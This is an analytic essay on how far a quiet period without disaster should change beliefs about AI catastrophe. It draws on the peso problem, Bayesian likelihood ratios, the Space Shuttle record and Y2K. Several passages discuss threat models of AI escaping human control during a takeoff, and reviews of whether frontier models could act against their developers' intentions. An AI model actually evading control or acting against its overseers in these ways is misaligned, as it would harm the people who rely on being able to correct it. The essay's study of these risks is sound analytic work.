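# Judging claims of AI catastrophe before the decisive event has happened

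## The peso problem and why it bears on AI catastrophe

A peso problem is a difficulty in judging forecasts of rare, large events. If forecasters allow for such an event and it does not occur during the years used to grade them, their forecasts will look biased even if they had the odds exactly right. Economists named the problem after the Mexican peso, which investors in the early 1970s thought might lose much of its value. It did not do so until August 1976.

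Claims about advanced AI raise the same difficulty. Several prominent researchers and company heads put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 10 percent or more, and no such catastrophe has happened. They may be wrong, or they may be right and the absence of a catastrophe so far is roughly what we should expect. A quiet period is a stretch of time in which the decisive event, the one that would settle the claim, could have happened but did not. To choose between the two readings, we have to ask how likely a quiet period would be under each. Economists have worked on that question for half a century in a setting where they could calculate the likelihoods.

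### The Mexican episode and the name

Mexico held the peso at a fixed rate to the dollar for more than twenty years, yet Mexican banks paid much higher interest on deposits than comparable American banks did. Investors could apparently make a riskless profit by changing dollars into pesos, collecting the higher interest, and changing back at the same rate. An observer in 1975, with two decades of unbroken exchange-rate data, could reasonably have called the gap a market error. Then Mexico let the peso float, and it fell by 46 percent. One fall of that size can wipe out many years of extra interest, so the gap now looked like fair compensation for a risk that had been there all along.

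Economists usually credit Milton Friedman with coining the phrase "peso problem," but there is no firm evidence that he did. He supposedly read the interest gap as a sign that depositors feared a devaluation, which would fit his earlier views. *Milton Friedman and Exchange Rates in Developing Countries* (Edwards, 2020) recounts that he had argued since the early 1950s that fixed exchange rates let imbalances build up until governments must correct them with large, abrupt devaluations.

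The origin of the economic idea is better documented than the origin of the phrase. Obstfeld (1987), in *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior*, credited Kenneth Rogoff with first noticing how the problem upsets tests of market efficiency. Rogoff had studied peso futures, contracts for pesos at a later date, from before the devaluation, and that work went into his MIT doctoral dissertation, *Essays on expectations and exchange rate volatility* (1980). Obstfeld also credited Stephen Salant and Dale Henderson with the first theoretical analysis of a problem of this type, which examined the price of gold when governments might intervene in the market at any moment.

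Krasker (1980) used the phrase in the title of a journal article, *The 'peso problem' in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets*. A market is efficient in this sense if nobody could have predicted its errors from what people knew at the time. Krasker argued that the standard tests of efficiency can fail when there is a small probability of a large change in the exchange rate. Earlier researchers had judged the market for German marks against pounds inefficient during the German hyperinflation. Krasker constructed an alternative test, applied it to the same data, and reached the opposite conclusion. So from early on, the argument came with a test and was more than an excuse for forecasts that had not come true.

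The pattern is much older than the name. The American economist Irving Fisher described two cases in work that began in 1896 (Campbell, Koedijk and colleagues, 2007, *Irving Fisher and the UIP Puzzle*). According to *I discovered the peso problem* (Lothian, Pownall and Koedijk, 2013), he was the first to offer this kind of explanation. In one case, some American bonds paid out in gold and others in paper dollars, and the gap between their yields widened from 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points between 1893 and 1896. Fisher attributed this to the campaign for free coinage of silver, which made investors fear inflation and a weaker dollar. The Democrats, who had adopted the silver proposal, lost the 1896 election, and the dollar kept its value in gold.

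Fisher's other case was the Indian rupee. After years of decline, the rupee reached its legal par in 1898 and stayed there, yet investors kept demanding extra interest on rupee bonds for another two or three years because they expected a further fall, which never came. The holders of rupee bonds in 1899 and the holders of peso deposits in 1975 look alike if we judge them only by their errors, since both had priced in a drop that the data did not contain.

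Economists have since extended the idea beyond currencies. Martin Evans's survey *Peso Problems* applies it to any situation in which a possible sudden shift in the economy affects what rational people expect. According to a 2000 article from the Philadelphia Fed, prices that allow for an extreme possibility can make markets "look flawed, even if they are not."

### A worked example

If a currency has a 2 percent chance each month of falling by 46 percent and otherwise does not move, the correct forecast for next month is a loss of 0.02 × 46, or 0.92 percent. (The 46 percent is Mexico's figure, and the 2 percent is invented.) That exact loss never occurs. In a quiet month the forecast overstates the loss by 0.92 points, and in the month of the devaluation it understates it by about 45 points. Weighted by their chances, the two errors cancel, because 0.98 × 0.92 and 0.02 × 45.08 both come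 to 0.90.

An economist with two years of data has about a 62 percent chance (0.98^24) of seeing no devaluation. In that case, all 24 monthly forecasts will have been too gloomy by the same amount. The economist would find bias using any ordinary statistical test, although nobody could have forecast better. A longer record helps, but slowly. Even over ten years, the chance of seeing no devaluation is about 9 percent.

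A bad forecaster can have the same record. Someone who predicted a loss of 0.92 percent a month for a currency in no danger would also have been too pessimistic 24 times out of 24, so the errors alone cannot distinguish the two forecasters. To make progress, we have to compare how probable the period without a devaluation was on each view of the currency, which requires three terms.

The monthly 2 percent is a hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in the next unit of time given that it has not happened yet. If a hundred such currencies are still pegged at the start of a month, about two will have left their pegs by the end of it. A hazard rate can rise for years without the event happening.

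Prior odds measure how strongly someone favours one hypothesis over another before seeing the new evidence. If an investor thinks there is a one in five chance that the peg is fragile, with the 2 percent hazard, and a four in five chance that it is perfectly safe, the investor's prior odds of fragility are 1 to 4.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Twenty-four quiet months have a 62 percent chance if the peg is fragile and a 100 percent chance if it is safe, so the ratio is 0.62. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by this ratio gives 0.62 to 4, or a probability of about 13 percent that the peg is fragile. Two years of calm should therefore lower the investor's estimate a little from the initial 20 percent. It would be a mistake to stay at 20 percent because "it's a peso problem," or to drop to zero.

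### Obstfeld's model

In the example, the exchange rate stays fixed until the currency collapses. Real exchange rates move all the time, and in the 1970s and 1980s their movements did not fit the theory. If deposits in one currency pay more interest than deposits in another, investors should expect the first currency to fall against the second. Obstfeld compared the dollar with the yen, the French franc, the German mark and sterling between February 1975 and January 1985. For all four, the interest gap on average predicted a move in the wrong direction. Obstfeld then built a model in which traders make no mistakes and the data still show this pattern.

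In the model a government may, in any period, permanently expand the money supply, which would push the currency down. Four quantities matter:

- π is the chance that the expansion comes next period, given that it has not come yet (a hazard rate).
- μ is the size of the expansion that currently threatens.
- ρ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, is the share of that threat that on average carries over into the next period. The threat therefore fades if nothing happens.
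- λ measures how strongly today's exchange rate responds to the fall that traders expect.

Obstfeld imagines an economist whose data stop before the expansion occurs. The traders forecast that the currency will fall next period by πρμ/D, where D = 1 + λ[1 − (1 − π)ρ]. The numerator is the chance-times-size product from the worked example. D is at least 1 and shrinks the forecast, because the currency has already fallen part of the way in anticipation.

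In a sample without the event, the forecasts look biased. When μ is positive, they are too pessimistic by an average of [1 + λ(1 − ρ)]πρμ/D per period. If the economist could also include periods with an expansion in the average, the bias would be zero.

The forecasts also get the direction wrong. Month after month, traders who have made no error of reasoning predict a fall, and the currency rises. The exchange rate already reflects fear of the expansion, so each period that passes without one reduces that fear a little and the currency rises, on average by λ(1 − ρ)πρμ/D. If, for example, π is 0.02, ρ is 0.9, λ is 5 and the threatened expansion is 50 percent, traders forecast a fall of about 0.57 percent, the currency rises by about 0.28 percent on average, and the forecast misses by 0.85 percentage points.

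This second result depends on the assumption that the threat fades. Obstfeld included it to reflect the idea that people give less weight to a possible policy change the longer it fails to happen. As ρ approaches 1, the average rise disappears but the apparent bias remains. Whether the threat from AI fades with time is disputed, because the systems grow more capable even while no catastrophe occurs.

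The last result is that the variance of the errors changes over time, even when the variance of the ordinary shocks to the economy does not. In the simplest version, where ρ is 0 and the shocks are independent, the variance of the errors before the expansion equals the variance of the ordinary noise plus π times the variance of the threatened jump, and afterwards only the ordinary noise is left. In quiet data more generally, the squared errors tend to be large when the forecast fall is large. Standard significance tests often assume a constant variance, so an economist who applies them here can misjudge the strength of the evidence as well as the bias.

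Obstfeld did not think this settled the matter. He considered two rival explanations of the anomaly, and found speculative bubbles unlikely but payment for risk worth pursuing. The model shows that sensible forecasters can produce a record this bad, but not whether a particular group of forecasters was sensible, which economists later found ways to test. Obstfeld called the peso problem "essentially one of small-sample inference" and said the cure would be data on many similar episodes, including some in which the event happened.

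### Kinds of AI claim

"AI may cause a catastrophe" can refer to several different claims, and a quiet period has very different implications for them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several of these claims. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, gave a figure in 2023, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave one on another occasion. Researchers who publish at leading AI conferences answered a question about the risk in a 2023 survey. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) summarises an older estimate from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*.

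| Who | Probability | By when | On what condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 1 in 10 | the coming century | none | existential catastrophe |
| Bengio | 20% | no date | none stated | "turns out catastrophic" |
| Amodei | 10–25% | no date | none stated | something goes badly wrong at the scale of civilisation |
| 2023 survey | at least 10%, according to 38% of respondents | no date | AI can outperform humans on all tasks | "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" |

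Only Ord's estimate has a deadline, so only his implies a hazard rate with few further assumptions about timing. Spread evenly over a hundred years, one in ten is about 0.1 percent a year, though Ord need not spread it evenly. The figures from Bengio and Amodei imply no rate for any particular year, so someone who holds them can always say that the time has not come. The survey answers are conditional on AI being able to outperform people at everything, so the years before that happens do not count against the respondents. Some well-known warnings give no number. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", which is consistent with almost any record.

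The outcome column matters as much as the dates. Ord defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which includes both extinction and a collapse from which the survivors never recover. In a speech on the Australian Treasury's website (2026), an Australian minister used extinction to mean the complete loss of the species, then quoted Ord's odds of 1 in 6 for the coming century. Those odds are for existential catastrophe from all causes, which is a wider category. Such slips are easy to make, and they change what would count as the decisive event. Suppose an AI-assisted pandemic killed a hundred million people and civilisation then recovered. A forecast of mass death would have come true, but a forecast of extinction or of existential catastrophe in Ord's sense would not.

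A looser claim is that AI makes some other disaster more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* uses Ord's term "risk factor" for anything that can raise the probability of an existential catastrophe without directly being one. If AI helped to bring about a nuclear war, people could argue for a long time about whether the forecast of an AI catastrophe had come true.

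### Where the comparison is weak

Economists developed the concept of the peso problem for asset prices. Applying it to AI is an analogy, not an established use of the term, and the analogy fails in several ways.

The gap between peso and dollar interest rates in Mexico reflected a forecast that people had backed with money. Anyone who kept savings in dollars for fear of a devaluation gave up the higher peso rate every month that the devaluation didn't come. The AI figures above come from a book, a survey and public remarks. The people who gave them may lose some reputation if they are wrong, but usually no money.

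Economists could also look at other currencies. Corsetti and Marin draw on about a century of exchange-rate data, including crises. *Fixes of the Forward Discount Puzzle* measures the size of the peso problem from the many times countries in the European Monetary System reset their exchange rates. Obstfeld asked for this kind of evidence, and there is none for AI catastrophe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that an insurer prices a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, the "reference class", but that human extinction from AI has no such class. The same essay concedes that this is a matter of degree, because no reference class is ever clearly the correct one.

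*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the gap is more fundamental. Everyone in Mexico knew what a devaluation was, but analysts cannot yet list the large-scale AI harms to which they would attach probabilities. The paper argues that inferring future risks only from past experience, which it calls the Lucretius problem, makes this worse. It proposes generating and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically. The essay on unreliable probabilities is more sceptical and concludes that policy should not rest on such numbers. On either view, it is hard to infer a precise hazard rate, including a rate of zero, from the record so far.

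The peso did fall, so calling a situation a peso problem half suggests that a devaluation is coming. But Fisher's rupee investors waited just as patiently for a fall, and the rupee held. If economists had named the problem after the rupee, the analogy might appeal more to people who think fears about AI are overdone.

Finally, economists survived the 1976 devaluation and could explain it afterwards. The Australian minister remarked that recovery is possible after even very large economic shocks, whereas extinction leaves no survivors. Any record that people can examine will therefore show no human extinction, however high the risk was. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes would leave no one to observe them. It applies fully only to extinction. A catastrophe that killed millions would leave plenty of people to record it, so the peso case is a closer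 comparison for claims about disasters of that size.

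## How far a quiet period should change your mind

In the currency example, two years without a devaluation lowered the investor's estimate of the probability that the peg was fragile from 20 percent to about 13 percent. The same rule, prior odds times likelihood ratio, works for AI catastrophe.

Counting is the easiest way to see why the rule holds. Imagine 1,000 possible worlds that all look like ours today. In 500 of them AI is dangerous, with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over the next decade, and in the other 500 it is harmless. Ten years later, 450 of the dangerous worlds and all 500 harmless ones are still quiet. People in a quiet world should therefore put the odds of danger at 450 to 500, where they used to be 500 to 500. The odds have shrunk by a factor of 0.9, which is the likelihood ratio. With D for danger, N for no danger and Q for a quiet period, the general rule is

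P(D given Q) / P(N given Q) = [P(D) / P(N)] × [P(Q given D) / P(Q given N)].

If a forecaster's view implies hazard rates of h₁, h₂ and so on for successive years, the chance of a quiet period on that view is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)… up to the present year. For small hazards this is close to e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, the sum of those yearly rates. Hazard the forecaster expects in later years does not affect the result.

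A quiet period counts against a forecaster only to the extent that they expected a catastrophe during it. The likelihood ratio between their view and the view that there is no risk is one minus the probability of catastrophe they gave for those years. If they gave 10 percent, the odds of their view being right relative to the no-risk view fall by a tenth, regardless of how long the period was.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 20 percent risk of catastrophe spread evenly over 75 years, and another gives a 50 percent risk within three years. We compare each forecast separately with the view that there is no risk, starting from even odds.

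| | 20% over 75 years | 50% within 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard per year | 0.3% | 20.6% |
| Belief in the forecast after 1 quiet year | 49.9% | 44% |
| After 3 quiet years | 49.8% | 33% |
| Quiet years needed to bring belief down to 5%, if the hazard continued | about 990 | about 13 |

Three quiet years reduce belief in the bolder forecast to one chance in three and barely change belief in the slower one. Even if all 75 years passed quietly, belief in the slower forecast would fall only to 44 percent, because that forecaster always thought a quiet outcome four times as likely as a catastrophe. But a forecast that loses almost nothing when a year passes quietly also gains no support from it, so the slow forecaster can't cite the quiet record as evidence.

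### Repeated warnings

People who warn of AI catastrophe are often accused of crying wolf, because they worried about each new generation of models and each one turned out to be fine. One reply compares them to a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against taking 100 milligrams because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 and 500 milligrams. The patient then concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams, and dies.

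The doctor warned only that each dose had a modest chance of being fatal, and events with a modest chance usually don't happen. But this reply works only if the chance really was modest. Two numerical examples show how much the size of the chance matters.

Some people feared that each new type of Western weapon sent to Ukraine might provoke Russia into using a tactical nuclear weapon. Suppose that one theory gives each such delivery a 2 percent chance of doing so, and a rival theory gives it none. If the first theory is true, there is still a 94 percent chance (0.98³) that three deliveries will pass without a nuclear strike. Someone who began by thinking the two theories equally likely should therefore lower the probability of the first only from 50 to 48.5 percent after three such deliveries. Anyone who announced at that point that the fear had been proven wrong would be reading far too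 much into the evidence.

Suppose a pundit says at every election that there is a 90 percent chance the winning party will abolish democracy. A listener would put the chance at 0.00001 percent, but thinks the pundit is equally likely to be right, so averages the two figures and gets 45 percent. Democracy then survives three elections. The chance of that was one in a thousand (0.1³) if the pundit was right, and almost 100 percent if the listener was. The listener should now put the probability that the pundit is right at about 0.1 percent, down from 50 percent, and the chance that the next winner will abolish democracy at about 0.09 percent, down from 45 percent.

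Both records contain three false alarms, so "they have been wrong before" is a weak argument until we know what probability those people gave. Many warnings about AI come without one, which lets both sides cheat. A critic can treat "this might be dangerous" as if it had meant 90 percent, and someone who spoke as though disaster were imminent can say later that they meant only 2 percent.

### Does the hazard from AI have to rise?

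The doctor also has the advantage that every substance is toxic at some dose, so the chance of harm must rise with the dose until harm is certain. The risk of death rises with age in the same way, so if commentators wrongly predict a 90-year-old leader's death every year, we should keep using the actuary's table. Nothing comparable forces up the chance that an elected party will abolish democracy, so after a series of failed warnings about that, a listener should return to whatever low estimate they started with.

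People who use the drug example usually group AI with drugs and old age. They argue that AI systems grow more powerful over time, and that it would be very surprising if no future system could ever help terrorists or break into important computer networks. On this view, the only dispute is about when AI will reach that threshold.

I think this is right about capability, but it doesn't establish that the hazard must rise, because the hazard also depends on protection.

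*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the hazard of catastrophe as rising with the capability of the best model and scaled down by a growing stock of safety knowledge. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it beats top experts at nearly everything.

In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that goes through this period at full speed, in 18 months, has a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If it does safety research first and then follows the same path of development, with its spare computing power still going to safety, the risk can be as low as 8 percent for the same final level of capability.

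These figures are illustrative. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. The model also assumes that unprotected danger grows with capability, so it can't be evidence for that claim. It does show that anyone who treats AI like the drug must first argue that capability will grow faster than protection. That may well be true, but it is a disputable claim about laboratories and governments, unlike the fact that a large enough dose of the drug is toxic. Even if the hazard from AI rises for a decade, it could then fall as defences improve, leaving a total risk well below 100 percent.

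Gan also separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from using a model of a given capability, and it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. The patient who doubles the dose faces something like a step hazard. A quiet year would be evidence about state hazard, but it would be evidence about step hazard only to the extent that laboratories made progress that year.

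The timing of the risk matters as much as its total. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same 75 percent risk and places three quarters of the cumulative hazard in the last three months of a full-speed takeoff. If the takeoff lasts 18 months, the first 15 have about a 71 percent chance of passing quietly. Someone who began with even odds between this view and a no-risk view would then give this view a 41 percent chance of being right. If the same total hazard were spread evenly over the 18 months, the chance of 15 quiet months would be 31 percent, and the even odds would fall to 24 percent. Quiet years before the takeoff would not count against either version, since both place all the hazard within the takeoff.

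### The hope function

How many doses must the patient in the drug example survive before the doctor admits that the drug is harmless? The doctor can answer only if they said beforehand how likely it was that the drug had a lethal dose, and what that dose might be. The answer then follows from a result that *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) explains with the example of a lost letter.

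There is an 80 percent chance that a letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and it is equally likely to be in any of them. After you open four drawers and find them empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80 to 67 percent, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10 to 17 percent. This is the same as having ten equally likely places, eight in the desk and two elsewhere. Ruling out four drawers leaves six places, of which four are in the desk and one is the next drawer.

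In general, let n be the number of drawers, L₀ the initial chance that the letter is in the desk, and i the number of drawers already searched. The long-run and short-run chances are

Lᵢ = L₀(n − i) / (n − iL₀) and Sᵢ = L₀ / (n − iL₀).

If a forecast spreads the risk of catastrophe evenly over a fixed period, each quiet year should lower the total risk that remains but raise the risk for the next year. For example, if someone gives a 20 percent risk over ten years, five quiet years should lower the total to 11 percent and raise the next year's risk from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. With a 90 percent forecast, the next year's risk rises much more, from 9 to 16 percent after five quiet years, while the total falls to 82 percent. After nine quiet years, the total should be 47 percent, all of it in the final year.

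A forecaster can therefore sound more urgent each year while growing less sure of the whole theory, without contradiction, as long as they keep the original deadline. Someone who predicted a 20 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years, and at year five predicts 20 percent over the next ten, has ignored the five quiet years unless they have learned something else that raises the risk.

It also depends on there being a deadline. Suppose instead that AI has a one in five chance of being dangerous and that, if it is, the risk of catastrophe is a constant 10 percent a year with no end date. The risk in the first year is again 2.0 percent. After five quiet years, the risk for the next year is 1.3 percent, because doubt about the danger has grown and no deadline is getting closer. Two people can therefore agree on this year's risk and still disagree about whether a quiet spell should make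 them more worried about the following year.

People find this hard. Falk and colleagues gave the desk problem, and an equivalent one about waiting for a late bus, to 61 students. None produced a correct set of numbers, and only 12 got both directions right. About two thirds of the answers came from holding one number fixed. Some students kept the total at 80 percent however many drawers were empty. Others kept each drawer at 10 percent and subtracted that from the total for each empty drawer.

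People can make both mistakes when they argue about AI. Someone who gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe over ten years, and after five quiet years still gives 20 percent for the remaining five, has made the first. Someone who subtracts two points for each quiet year has made the second and arrives at 10 percent, which is close to the correct 11. The error is much larger for the 90 percent forecast, where subtracting nine points a year gives 45 percent and the correct answer is 82.

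The researchers then redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, and a third of a new group of 54 students solved the problem. None of them then solved the bus problem, which has the same structure. Waiting for a catastrophe is more like waiting for a bus than searching a desk, so good intuitions about a lost letter may not help much in judging a quiet period.

### What zero failures can rule out

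So far the forecaster has supplied the hazard. Statisticians can also estimate the largest risk consistent with a record in which the event has never happened. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simple formula to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication. If none of n patients has had the complication, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n.

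This "rule of three" comes from finding the risk p that would produce n successes in a row only 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The approximation is good for n above 30, and for smaller n the equation is easy to solve directly. If we treated ten quiet years of AI as ten independent trials with the same risk, by this standard they would rule out only yearly risks above 26 percent.

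The upper limit is not an estimate of the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) illustrates the difference with two dyes used in medical imaging. The older dye caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one had caused none in 167. For the new dye, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent, twelve times the known risk of the old dye, while the observed frequency is zero. Neither number is a sensible basis for choosing between the dyes.

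Statisticians often try to avoid this by starting from a supposedly neutral prior. Winkler and colleagues found that the usual neutral priors give very different estimates when there are no events in the data. Most of them also assign a 50 percent probability to the risk being above 50 percent, which nobody believes of a medical dye. When they instead used what doctors knew about the old dye, they estimated the next patient's risk at 0.022 percent. With no events, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. AI catastrophe has no comparable earlier case on which to base one, which is a large part of why careful people can look at the same quiet record and still disagree widely.

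### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger broke apart on the 25th flight, in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of the risk had differed by a factor of a thousand. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he put the working engineers' figure at roughly 1 in 100 per flight and the managers' at 1 in 100,000. On the managers' figure, he pointed out, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. (The exact figure is 274 years.)

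The 24 successful flights could not settle this dispute. If the risk per flight was 1 in 100, there was a 79 percent chance of 24 successes in a row, and if it was 1 in 100,000, they were almost certain. Someone who began by giving the engineers a 50 percent chance of being right should have lowered it only to 44 percent. Yet Feynman found that reviewers often accepted a risk because the Shuttle had already flown with it and come back. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

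The history of other rockets provided better evidence. Of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, and Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs. The Shuttle had two such boosters, so that rate implies a risk of about 1 in 25 per flight. Counting this history as one failure in 25 earlier flights, then adding the Shuttle's 24 successes, gives an estimate of 1 in 49 for the next flight. That is about twice the engineers' figure and 2,000 times the managers'.

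NASA later used three decades of experience to calculate what the risk had been. The study put it at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, including Challenger's last, according to a Florida Today report relayed in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011). *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reproduces a slightly lower NASA figure of 1 in 12 for the first flight and lists an earlier analysis by Weatherwax that arrived at 1 in 35.

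| Risk per flight | Source of the estimate | Chance of 24 successes | Belief after 24 successes, starting at even odds against the managers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA managers | 99.98% | – |
| 1 in 100 | engineers | 79% | 44% |
| 1 in 35 | Weatherwax | 50% | 33% |
| 1 in 12 | NASA's later figure for the first flight, applied to all 24 | 12% | 11% |
| 1 in 9, then 1 in 10 | NASA's later study, as reported in 2011 | 7% | 7% |

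The last row shows that correct updating does not guarantee a correct answer, especially when the observer compares only two possibilities. If the later study is right, the clean record was lucky, and an observer who updated correctly would have moved a long way towards the managers, who were wrong by a factor of about 10,000. The upper limit would have been a useful check. For 24 successes it is 11.7 percent, or about 1 in 9, so the record did not quite exclude even the worst of NASA's later figures.

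The Shuttle programme manager, John Shannon, said in 2011 that there had been no way to know the real risk at the time. That is fair about the exact number. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the risk before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would then have found, because the causes of the Challenger accident and the 2003 loss of Columbia were still unknown or underappreciated. But the engineers, Weatherwax and the record of other rockets all pointed to a risk hundreds or thousands of times higher than the managers' figure.

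*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the Shuttle's risk did not improve appreciably over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The risk fell substantially only after accidents had exposed them. The accidents were also far more informative than the successes. The 24 safe flights multiplied the odds that the engineers were right, rather than the managers, by 0.79, while the loss of Challenger multiplied them by 1,000.

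## Why a disaster may be absent although the risk is high

The Space Shuttle flew safely 24 times before the Challenger disaster, although the danger was there on every flight. People who think AI is dangerous can argue that its risk may likewise be high even though no catastrophe has happened. They usually give one of four explanations: AI may not yet be capable enough to cause a catastrophe, precautions may have prevented one, we may have been lucky, or nobody would be left to notice if one had happened.

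Any of these could be true. They are also easy to misuse, because a good enough explanation makes the quiet record count for nothing. Suppose someone thinks AI is dangerous and that, without any special explanation, there was only a 20 percent chance of getting this far without a catastrophe. Call that chance q. They then add that a safeguard may have kept things quiet. If w is the chance, given that AI is dangerous, that the safeguard was good enough to prevent any catastrophe, the likelihood ratio against the no-risk view is

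w + (1 − w)q.

With w at 10 percent, the ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.28. With w at 50 percent it is 0.6, and with w at 100 percent it is 1, so the quiet record no longer counts against the danger. The argument therefore depends on w, and raising w requires evidence for the safeguard other than the quiet record.

### AI has not been capable enough

This explanation currently has the best evidence. Anthropic concluded in its *Risk Report* (2026) that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI agents, reviewed that judgment in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed with it as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards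 or to training meant to make the models behave well, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." The review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

If the reviewers are right, even someone who expects much more capable systems to cause a catastrophe should have expected no disaster up to July 2026, so the likelihood ratio for that period is close to 1.

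The faster AI has improved, the more of the record comes from weak systems. METR measures this improvement by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase each year. The best public models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025, and now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

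Suppose, for illustration, that the monthly risk of catastrophe is proportional to the time horizon and that the horizon has always doubled every 3.6 months. Half of all the risk so far would then have come in the last 3.6 months, and the next 3.6 months would add as much risk as the entire past. The whole past would carry only as much risk as about 5.2 months at today's level (3.6 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). If today's risk were 1 percent a month, the chance of no catastrophe so far would be 95 percent, compared with 62 percent if the risk had been 1 percent a month throughout the four years since ChatGPT came out. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, which would make the past risk equal to about ten months at today's level.

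Nobody has shown that risk is proportional to the time horizon, and the horizon is an uncertain measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

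A more basic objection is that benchmarks overstate what models can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates of the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, past systems were even weaker than the benchmarks suggest. The absence of a disaster so far is then even less informative, but the danger is also likely to be further off.

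Capability tests are the obvious independent evidence here, but they are becoming less useful. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were not hard enough to put an upper limit on what the model could do. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, although the catastrophic risk from them was still low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a companion assessment, which estimated that recent progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range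 of 1.3 to 3 times.

"It isn't capable enough yet" therefore explains the absence of a disaster better in 2023 than in 2027. It becomes an excuse if forecasters move the threshold, because they can then say after each harmless generation of models that the next is the dangerous one, and never lower their estimate. To avoid this, they have to say in advance which capability would make models dangerous and how much risk they expect once models have it. Anthropic has at least put its thresholds in writing, though its August report lists changes to two of them since the previous report. There may be good reasons for the changes, but forecasters who refer to a threshold have to specify which version they mean.

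Sceptics can misuse the same facts. If they cite ten years of harmless AI as evidence about systems that did not exist for most of that time, they are counting years in which those systems could not have caused a disaster. Some people who fear AI go further and argue that safety can be tested only before a critical point, after which nobody could correct a failure.

### Precautions: the example of Y2K

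In the 1990s many computers stored years as two digits, so they could not tell 2000 from 1900. Programmers spent years repairing them, at a worldwide cost usually estimated in the hundreds of billions of dollars. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the problem had never been serious.

The useful evidence on whether the Y2K bug was serious comes from countries that did little to fix it, since people on both sides of the debate expected countries that made the repairs to be fine. Suppose that a serious bug had a 50 percent chance of causing grave disruption in an unprepared country and a 2 percent chance in a prepared one, while a minor bug would have caused none in either. A quiet day then multiplies the odds that the bug was serious by 0.98 if the country was prepared and by 0.5 if it was not. Quiet days in three unprepared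 countries multiply the odds by 0.125, if the outcomes were independent.

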